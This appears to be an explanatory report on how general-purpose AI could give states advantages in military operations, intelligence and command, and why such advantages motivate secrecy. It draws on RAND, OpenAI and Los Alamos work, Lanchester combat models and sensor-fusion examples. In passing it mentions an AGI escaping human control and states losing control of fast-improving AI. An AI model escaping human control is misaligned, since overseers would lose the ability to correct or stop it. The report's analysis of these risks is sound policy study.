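# Strategic advantages of general-purpose AI in war, intelligence and command, and why they motivate secrecy

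## General-purpose AI, its three state uses, and the kinds of evidence

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing code, summarizing documents and drafting plans. Governments want it for military operations, for intelligence analysis, and to help commanders and political leaders make decisions. Some of the advantages they hope to gain would last even if a rival learned of them. For example, an army that uses AI to plan its supply convoys faster keeps most of the benefit after the enemy hears about the software. But if the army has used AI to find a way into the enemy's radar network, the enemy can close it after finding out, so the army has a reason to keep it secret. It remains unsettled how large such secrecy-dependent advantages are and how much of the secrecy around government AI they explain.

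### AGI, frontier models and the state of the technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, such as analysis, writing and programming. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires all or almost all cognitive tasks, and calls AGI hypothetical. The report is a synthesis written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results.

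Military use was part of the idea of AGI from early on. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions, including one from 1997 by Mark Gubrud, who described systems usable in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI instead defines AGI by economically valuable work, and its contract with Microsoft tied the term to $100 billion in profits, according to press reports. These definitions describe different events, since a system could earn that sum and still be poor at planning a military campaign. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) accordingly treats AGI as a family of related concepts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes a point that is more useful for states, which is that some strategically relevant kinds of AI can arrive before or after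 AGI. For example, a model that was excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else would matter to a general staff right away.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Others define the term differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI, and cites a 2025 California law that sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that training compute has become a poor measure and prefers performance, counting any system no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares a model with those that developers have widely deployed for at least twelve months. Performance tests require someone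 to run the model, so they miss any model that nobody outside a laboratory knows about.

As of December 2026, the best models finish some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It times people on a set of tasks, then finds how long a task a model can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that by May a later Anthropic model had completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours. In mathematics, leading systems had already reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions when Bengio and colleagues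 published their report in February.

Models do less well where nobody can check the answer quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, added open-ended tasks to the older coding ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful; in another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. States can therefore expect more from models in breaking into computer networks, where an attempt either works or fails and a model can practise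 thousands of times, than in judging whether a rival's leader is bluffing, which is hard to check.

### Three uses

Military operations include planning, logistics, cyber operations and the direction of unmanned vehicles. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, describes planning against an enemy who reacts in terms of depth, meaning how many decisions ahead a planner can reliably work out the consequences. Suppose an attacker is planning its supply lines and the defender leaves a port lightly held. An attacker who looks four decisions ahead sees an easy capture and a shorter supply line, but at the sixth decision the defender cuts the only road inland and the attacker runs out of fuel. The attacker needs a depth of six to see this trap, so going from three to five does not help. More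 computing power may therefore bring no visible benefit until depth passes the length of the traps that matter, and then a sudden one. This is also a reason for secrecy, since an enemy who overestimates how far it can out-plan its opponent will set traps that the opponent sees through. Pruet and colleagues offer no measurement of planning depth in any real army, and they work for a company that sells the technology.

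Cyber operations come closest to what models already do well. In the testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research institution RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

Intelligence analysis has four stages: collection (gathering messages, images and documents), processing (translating and sorting them), assessment (judging what they mean) and warning (telling leaders in time). One task is to find a hidden military unit from traces that reveal little individually, such as fuel orders, flight schedules and a change in the unit's radio habits. A human analyst can read only a small part of this material. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that AI brings a risk of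 enemies "finding us because we have patterns in the way we do operations." Current models are well suited to collection and sorting. Assessment depends more on judgment, and the November results give less reason for confidence in models at that stage.

Command decisions are choices among courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. A commander who must reopen a blocked strait might ask an AI system for several plans, each with its likely losses, duration and risk of widening the war. Such software is decision support as long as a person formally makes the decision. The hoped-for gains are speed and better options, but they are hard to verify because the commander carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone. Some experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed also saw a danger in speed, since leaders with less time to think may escalate by mistake.

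In all three uses, the model is only part of the advantage. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the same interviewers that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. The US government appears to agree. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to give their national security staff the most advanced frontier models without delay, and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. That phrase is close to what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep doing so.

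### Capabilities that depend on secrecy

A clandestine capability is a military or intelligence capability that loses much of its effect if the adversary learns of it. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence*, which describes research by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, uses nearly the same definition. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) contrast these capabilities with ordinary arms, such as a new tank, which still works after the enemy has heard of it.

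The clearest example is a software flaw. Suppose an agency finds one in the program that runs a rival's air defences, and writes code that exploits it to switch the radars off. The flaw is called a zero-day vulnerability because the program's maker does not know of it and so has had zero days to repair it. As long as the maker remains unaware, the exploit might be as useful as a squadron of bombers. Once the rival learns of the flaw and installs a patch, the exploit no longer works on any patched machine. The patch is a countermeasure, a step that an adversary takes to cancel a capability it has learned of. The rival may not even need a spy to learn of the flaw, because its own engineers or AI could find it.

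Most of the tasks above are mixed cases. For example, a better logistics planner is more like the tank, but the traps it sets are more like the flaw.

### Classification and the four things a state can hide

Governments protect such secrets by law. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials classify information at three levels according to the harm they expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that harm. Anyone who reads it must have clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. For information under exceptional threat, a few senior officials can set up a special access program, which restricts it to a small group. But Green and Long report that participants in classified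 war games often lack access to the programs in question, so the capabilities appear as what one wargamer called "magic pixie dust".

Under the order, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls, or has others produce on its behalf. A company's unreleased model is therefore not classified merely because it is powerful, and the company may have commercial reasons for keeping quiet about it. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. In 2009, the drafters had therefore already recognized the problem that Neuberger describes, but their rule does not stop a foreign model from compiling the same facts.

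What a state hides about an AI system may be any of four things:

- **That the system exists.** US agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, if the fact of their existence is itself classified.
- **How well it performs.** The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. Everyone knows about the models and about the tests, and the government decides who sees the results.
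- **How the state uses it.** An intelligence service might admit that it has bought a commercial model and hide whose messages the model reads.
- **What it has discovered.** British signals intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it private for years before others published the idea, as Pruet and colleagues recall. An agency whose AI found a mathematical weakness in a rival's codes would have the same reason to keep quiet.

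A rival that learns a system exists may spend more on defence in general, without knowing where to spend it. If it learns of a particular discovery, such as the flaw in the radar program, it knows exactly what to repair. AI also differs most from older weapons in its discoveries, because the system that makes them can be on public sale while the most valuable ones are kept secret.

### What the evidence can show

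Knowledge about all this comes from six kinds of evidence, and they answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic argument | A route by which AI could give an advantage, and the assumptions the route needs | Whether the assumptions hold, and how large the advantage would be |
| Formal model | Which choice follows from stated incentives, for instance when hiding pays better than revealing | Whether real governments face those incentives |
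| History | What states hid or revealed in the past, and how rivals responded | Whether AI resembles submarines or stealth aircraft closely enough |
| Experiment | How models or people perform on a set task under controlled conditions | How they would perform against an enemy who adapts |
| Systems in use | That a military or an agency has fielded a tool, and for what work | How much of any success the tool caused |
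| Official record | What a government has ordered, funded or classified | What the classified part contains |

The evidence throughout the table is skewed because the public record omits the most successful secrets. If a state has ten hidden capabilities, of which rivals uncover three and the state reveals two, a historian will find only the five that are no longer secret, and could wrongly conclude that such secrets never last. Some of the missing cases become public later, but this can take decades. The American order lets officials initially classify a document for up to 25 years, so a file from 2026 could stay closed until 2051.

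Governments often calculate what to reveal to the public. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu describe how China and Russia disclose advanced weapons selectively to gain an advantage. In the full text, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), they write that most states conceal or exaggerate their power and that the historical record is therefore "often subject to sampling bias", which is partly why they use formal models. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a government may show part of a capability so that rivals waste money on defences against something they only half understand. The record can therefore overstate or understate what states have, so nobody can correct for the error by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

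Companies filter the evidence too. In November METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, an interpretation that the unreleased models ruled out. Public research on frontier AI also has gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, acknowledges that military uses matter but excludes them from its scope.

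How much an observer should infer from the absence of any public sign of, say, an AI-built cyber weapon depends on how often such secrets leak. Suppose the observer starts out thinking it 20% likely that a certain state has one. If such a weapon would leave public traces nine times in ten, finding none lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would leave traces only one time in ten, finding none lowers the probability only to about 18%.

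## Strategic arguments that general AI gives one state an advantage

No state has yet used AGI in a war, so claims about its advantages rest on what people know about AI, weapons and governments. Some writers expect the first state that builds it to dominate the rest, while others expect gains like those from earlier military technologies, which rivals soon copied or learned to counter.

### RAND's five problems

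Mitre's Senate testimony of March 2025 draws on a paper that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published the month before. It lists five problems that AGI could cause for national security:

1. A state might suddenly acquire a wonder weapon, a capability that gives its first owner a large military advantage.
2. Power might shift between states as their armed forces adopt AGI.
3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that helps people without expertise make dangerous weapons.
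4. An AGI might escape human control and act on its own.
5. The race to build AGI might make war more likely.

Only wonder weapons and shifts in power give one state an advantage over another. The other problems endanger everyone. Mitre stressed in a later talk that progress on one problem can worsen another. For example, a government that rushes to get a wonder weapon before its rival makes the race more dangerous.

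Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a system that finds and exploits flaws in enemy networks so well that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate through cyberspace. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can launch them. The attacker would have to find every network the victim could retaliate from, enter them all unnoticed, and disable them at about the same time. The million expert programmers in Mitre's thought experiment could split up the search for flaws, but he doesn't estimate the chance of success. Even a successful cyber strike would leave the victim with its missiles.

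This advantage depends heavily on secrecy, since the victim could patch any flaw it learned of. A victim that learned only that such an attack was possible could still keep some of its cyber units offline in reserve. In his oral testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for routes to a wonder weapon and to plan for the possibility that China gets ahead.

The shifts in power that Mitre describes are slower and broader. AGI could change the balance between hiding forces and finding them, between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones, and between central and local command. He cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz to argue that adopting a new technology has mattered more in military history than inventing it first. Secrecy matters less for these shifts, because a rival that discovers an army has spent ten years reorganizing itself around AI cannot undo the change with a patch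 and may need ten years to copy it.

### Faster military science

Pruet and colleagues focus more on the speed of science than on any particular weapon. Their example is submarine detection. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles until late this century and deter attack because an enemy cannot find them. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, reaching the point it would otherwise have reached in 2130. That point is about fifty years after the submarines' planned retirement, yet in 2040 the last of the twelve will not have made its first deployment.

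One possible route is superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. Sensors made from them can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they need extreme cold, so they are awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using generative AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. They had no confirmed breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and a navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

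Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that jumps of this kind have already happened. They write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Pruet is also the first author of the OpenAI paper, so the two papers are not independent. They ask when an analyst ten or fifteen years ago would have expected certain results, given the pace of progress at the time:

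- **Protein structures.** Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, researchers would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s.
- **Weather simulation.** An AI model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. Faster computers alone would have given that speed in about 2045.
- **New materials.** AI found nearly 400,000 stable compounds. At the earlier rate of 2,500 a year, this would have taken 160 years.

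Pruet and colleagues picked fields in which AI had already succeeded, so their list does not show how fast military science as a whole will move, and experts disagree about that. They quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would keep researchers using those theories for longer. They also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Pruet and colleagues think the case for a large speed-up is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of it.

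Generous and colleagues make a more specific argument about cost. They imagine six mathematicians from different fields looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. Each earns $20,000 a month, and together they have one promising idea a year. Each idea therefore costs roughly a million dollars and will probably fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that an AI system can generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each try costs 30 cents, so the AI would find as much per dollar as the mathematicians even if each try were only one three-millionth as likely to succeed. Long shots that no agency would have paid for become worth trying, which they compare to strip-mining.

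The argument works only where answers are quick and easy to check. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, so a failed attempt wastes almost no time or effort. Generous and colleagues treat new ways to identify undersea vehicles as similarly easy to check, which is less convincing, because a method that works on recorded data would still need trials at sea. A thousand attempts by one model may also share a blind spot, which would make them less useful than a thousand independent attempts.

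Faster science gives states another reason for secrecy. A rival that hears about a new superconductor would usually want to copy it, whereas one that hears about a software flaw would want to fix it. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told Pruet and colleagues that whoever "goes quiet" while turning AI into fusion power or a $500 electric car could own the world's economy. This secrecy protects a head start only until the rival makes the same discovery, which could happen sooner if AI makes research cheap for everyone.

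### Computing capacity and planning depth

If AI does more of the research, a country's stock of computer chips could become as important as its scientists. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a state with ten times its rival's AI computing would make discoveries decisively faster, but leave the question open. Only the United States and perhaps China will have the most important capabilities if these need far more computing than anyone has yet bought, but small groups could have them too if they need little.

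Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how much AI output of a given quality a country's computers can deliver continuously, and how long a government would need to redirect those computers to national purposes in an emergency. A country with many chips scattered among private companies could be worse off in a crisis than one with fewer chips that its army can use the next day.

A rival may be able to count data centers without learning what they are used for. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage doubts that outside signs alone could show whether a computer is doing civilian or military work.

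Computing power also limits how far ahead a planner can look. In the earlier example, an attacker had to look six decisions ahead to see the trap at the lightly held port. If each decision offers ten options, a planner who examines every sequence needs ten times as much computing for each further step.

| Decisions ahead | Sequences to examine | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | A lightly held port |
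| 4 | 10,000 | An easy capture and a shorter supply line |
| 5 | 100,000 | The same |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | The defender cuts the road and the attacker runs out of fuel |

Planning five decisions ahead instead of three takes a hundred times as much computing and doesn't change the attacker's choice. Another tenfold increase reverses that choice. Real planning software skips unpromising sequences of decisions, so the computing it needs grows more slowly.

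The defender has to guess how far ahead the attacker can see. Suppose the defender gains 10 if the attacker falls into the trap and loses 2 if the attacker sees through it, because the port was left weak for nothing. If p is the probability that the attacker cannot see six decisions ahead, the defender's expected gain is 10p − 2(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one in six. Setting traps can therefore make sense even if they will usually fail. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make such traps easier to design.

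An attacker that can see six decisions ahead has a reason to hide this ability, while an attacker without it gains by pretending to have it.

Looking further ahead has limits in war because the enemy can act unpredictably. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research center, Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfect planner would lose a good share of the time against an enemy that varies its choices. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, so that no computer can tell the enemy how the coin landed.

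Weisiger's historical case is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come, but the Allies could have encircled the attacking army if they had recognized the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan would still have been risky.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects his main claims. He expected superintelligence, meaning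 AI far better than people at almost everything, to leave other armed forces hopelessly outclassed within years. He thought that a lead of only months could be decisive, and that the advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed state.

More recent writers often use "decisive advantage" to mean something weaker than world domination. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) calls an economic lead decisive when it keeps widening and increasingly limits the follower's ability to compete.

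The military version of the argument has five steps:

1. Developers can build AI at or above the human level soon.
2. AI takes over AI research, so that the leader's head start grows.
3. The leader turns its better AI into better weapons, intelligence and factories before its rivals can respond.
4. These cancel the rivals' defenses, including their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
5. The leader keeps control of its AI and turns its military superiority into lasting political results.

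If one of the later steps fails, the leader may still have a large advantage, but not a decisive one. The first step is more plausible at the end of 2026 than it was when Bostrom wrote, and most of the dispute is about the later steps.

### A rival that is only slightly behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any state could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose that AI progress comes in numbered levels. A state at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, yet have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Catching up can be cheaper than leading, partly because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. The follower can also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level protects against a determined effort by a well-resourced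 state. A state that fears falling behind might also resort to sabotage or a preventive attack.

The usual reply is that progress will speed up once AI does the research. If the leader is three months ahead and AI improves by one level a month, the lead is three levels. If progress rises to five levels a month, the same three-month lead becomes fifteen levels, and the follower may have too little time to copy or steal anything useful. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is consistent with the start of this acceleration. But the estimate covers only one company, and the increase is much smaller than the fivefold one in the example.

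Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very fast progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a state that loses control of its AI gains no advantage from it.

RAND simulated the economic side of this question under a wide range of assumptions and found two outcomes. In one, technology spreads and the follower catches up. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. The feedback can be strong enough even without AI that improves itself, for example when products in use generate data for better products or when profits pay for more data centers. The simulations do not show which outcome is more likely in reality.

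In the same analysis, the follower gets much better returns from acting while the gap is still small. A leader therefore has a reason to hide how far ahead it is until the follower can no longer catch up easily.

### Nuclear weapons

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same time. It would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it. If a plan has 1,000 steps that must all work, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of working, the plan has only a 37% chance of success. A real plan would have some spare capacity, so this figure only illustrates how small risks add up.

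Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon replies that nuclear bombs do not have to arrive by missile. A threatened state could smuggle them into the enemy's cities in advance, or release them from underwater drones near ports. Russia is developing a nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, which missile defenses could not stop. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

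Fearon concedes that a state could have an advantage until these countermeasures are in place. AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against nuclear forces as they are now deployed. It might also remove every enemy intrusion from a state's networks while shutting down the enemy's command systems, which would greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could prepare it without the enemy noticing. If the enemy noticed, the attack would lose much of its surprise.

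### Limited wars and political will

Weisiger points out that even a decisive battlefield victory may not bring the political result the winner wanted. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it preferred. AGI might make this harder, because people who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may resist more stubbornly. Nuclear powers have also often struggled in conflicts with non-nuclear states.

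Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear-armed states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the better army. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

This is a good objection to world domination but a weaker one to smaller aims, since a state that wants to take one island or hold one border does not have to govern a hostile country of forty million people. Fearon notes that Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable US forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Weisiger also accepts that AGI would bring real military gains, but he expects them to be smaller and shorter-lived than AGI's advocates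 do. He argues that each side in a war quickly learns to counter the other's innovations, as both sides have done with drones in Ukraine.

### The limits set by adoption

A state may have excellent AI and still be unable to use it. Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared this to sitting at a feast: if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat." Fearon describes the work needed to turn an idea into a working force. If an AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, train crews and rewrite procedures. They would also have to settle disputes between departments that want different things, which a better design would not do for them. Even modest changes to US nuclear warheads typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues.

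*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, makes the same point about national power in general. A state would have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost, and will sometimes fail.

The first state to adopt AGI could also lose its lead through accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a state's advantage depends on the benefit left after subtracting the damage AI causes. Suppose the first adopter gains 10 units of benefit a year from AI and loses 4 to accidents and disruption. A second country starts two years later, gains the same 10 and loses only 2. Eight years after the first country's adoption, both have a net gain of 48, and the second country is ahead from then on.

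The reply is that some uses of AI don't require wide adoption. A team of a few dozen people could use it to search for flaws in an enemy's software without new factories or a new doctrine for the whole army. Slow adoption also matters only relative to the enemy's. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues argued that the United States was badly placed in this respect because it had little ability to use the most powerful models for important defense work, while Chinese companies already worked closely with the Chinese army.

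Adoption and secrecy also conflict, because officers cannot train with a system they are not cleared to know about. This is less of a problem for a cyber weapon that a small team operates than for a planning system that every brigade has to use.

### Acting on the belief

Governments act on what they expect AI to do, even if those expectations are wrong. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought being first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's normal procedures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that the same expectation could drive an all-out race. They would prefer that the United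 States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

Weisiger concludes that leaders who share his doubts would have relatively little reason to keep AGI programs secret or to rush them. That follows if the purpose of secrecy is to win a race for dominance. But a government that does not expect to dominate anyone would still hide a flaw it found in a neighbor's radar network, because the flaw would be just as useful in a small war.

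## Analytic studies of future warfare

Mitre's testimony listed several military balances that AGI could shift, such as the balance between hiding and finding forces. Seven researchers, most of them his RAND colleagues, examined such balances in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, Phillips and colleagues, 2026). They expect AI to favor large numbers of cheap weapons, help hiders as well as finders, preserve today's mixed style of command, and strengthen cyber defense in the long run.

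### How the study works

Burdette and colleagues divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They ask what would change in each contest if human brainpower stopped being a bottleneck, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains. They call the result a preliminary assessment. Its conclusions rest on assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how an enemy will respond, not on measurements of how well any weapon or program performs.

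Other studies of future war have the same limit. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* relies on expert interviews, a private workshop and scenarios. These methods can identify a danger that planners had overlooked, but they cannot show how likely it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates states that try to hide nuclear weapons programs. It assumes that a program has a 50% chance of being found when the technologies for hiding and detecting it are equally good, a figure the modelers chose rather than measured. An endnote also cites evidence from 2024 that language models were approaching diminishing returns, which progress in 2026 contradicts.

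An explicit assumption does have one benefit, which is that a reader can change it and see whether the conclusion survives.

### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of very capable weapons. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. Burdette and colleagues think AI will make large numbers of cheaper weapons a better purchase for some purposes, although they expect expensive ones to keep important roles.

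AI changes the contest by replacing the pilot. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. According to ScienceBlog, the study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. Cheap one-way attack drones also now hit targets as precisely as expensive cruise missiles once did, a development Horowitz calls "precise mass".

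To show how numbers can make up for quality, the study uses Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy aircraft. Suppose one side has A aircraft, each of which destroys enemies at rate a, and the other side has B aircraft with rate b. Each side then loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

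dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the first side wins if aA² is larger than bB². Doubling the quality of each aircraft doubles a side's strength, but doubling the number of aircraft quadruples it.

In the study's example, 300 advanced jets meet 950 simpler drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones have 950², or 902,500, so they win with about 300 left.

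Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had an advantage of roughly nine to one over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. The RAND researchers think this is about the largest advantage any side can get against a sophisticated enemy. A fleet three times as large is enough to cancel it. If both types of aircraft cost the same, the larger fleet costs three times as much. But if the advanced aircraft costs 4.7 times as much as the simpler one, the larger fleet costs only 64% as much as the smaller one.

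This result is sensitive to the assumptions:

- **The ceiling on quality.** At a price ratio of 4.7, the larger fleet stops being cheaper once each advanced jet is worth more than about 22 simple ones. No fighter has had such an edge over a serious rival, but an AGI might design one.
- **The price.** CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* quotes an estimate of $25–30 million for one of the US Air Force's planned uncrewed fighters. That is about a tenth of the early estimate for the next crewed fighter, but it is also about a third of the price of an F-35. Three of them cost roughly as much as one F-35, so the saving disappears.
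- **The kind of battle.** If the battle broke up into one-on-one duels, strength would grow only in proportion to numbers. The jets would have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win with nearly 200 left.

The price explains why the RAND researchers warn the Pentagon against adding expensive features to every robotic aircraft. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, presents cheap drones as a way for the United States to defeat a major power that has more forces, but that power can build cheap drones too.

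### Hiding against finding

A mobile missile launcher is a truck that drives from one hiding place to another. A satellite image might show only a blurred shape under some trees, while a radio receiver picks up a short signal from somewhere in the same valley. Neither clue alone would justify firing a missile, but AI can quickly combine many such clues, a process called sensor fusion.

Suppose the launcher is in one of 10,000 squares on a map. Each sensor flags the right square 90% of the time, but also flags 10% of the empty squares, so a single sensor produces about 1,000 false alarms. If the searchers keep only squares that four independent sensors all flag, they have about one false alarm left and find the launcher about two times in three. They then have to strike before the launcher drives away.

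The defender can respond with decoys. An inflatable truck with a heater and a radio sets off several sensors at once, so agreement among them is no longer strong evidence of a real truck. With 50 decoys in the area, the searchers still have about 50 squares to choose from. A fifth sensor helps only if it detects something the decoys lack, such as the weight of a real truck on soft ground.

Burdette and colleagues expect AI to improve both hiding and detection, so that forces can still hide but need more sophisticated deception to do so. ScienceBlog describes their idea of "fog of war machines", software that plans deception the way other software plans a battle. It would move decoys, generate false radio traffic, send real troops out when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes let the enemy see a real unit if that adds to the confusion. Famous deceptions of the Second World War, such as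 the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs, whereas an army with this software could run deceptions all the time.

The study also gives a mathematical reason why hiders can keep up. Combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer in a reasonable time as the problem grows. For example, if a satellite sees ten similar trucks on each of three passes, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the sightings, and every decoy adds more. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and software often finds good answers to such problems. The searchers don't need the best answer if a good one leads them to the launcher. The stronger reason is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it doesn't have.

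Edward Geist, one of the RAND researchers, had made a similar argument earlier in *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019). He and Blumenthal suggested that armies could use AI to arrange decoys, false signals and real equipment into patterns that make no sense to people or machines. An army could also add flaws typical of fakes to its genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy never gets clean examples of real traffic to train its detectors on.

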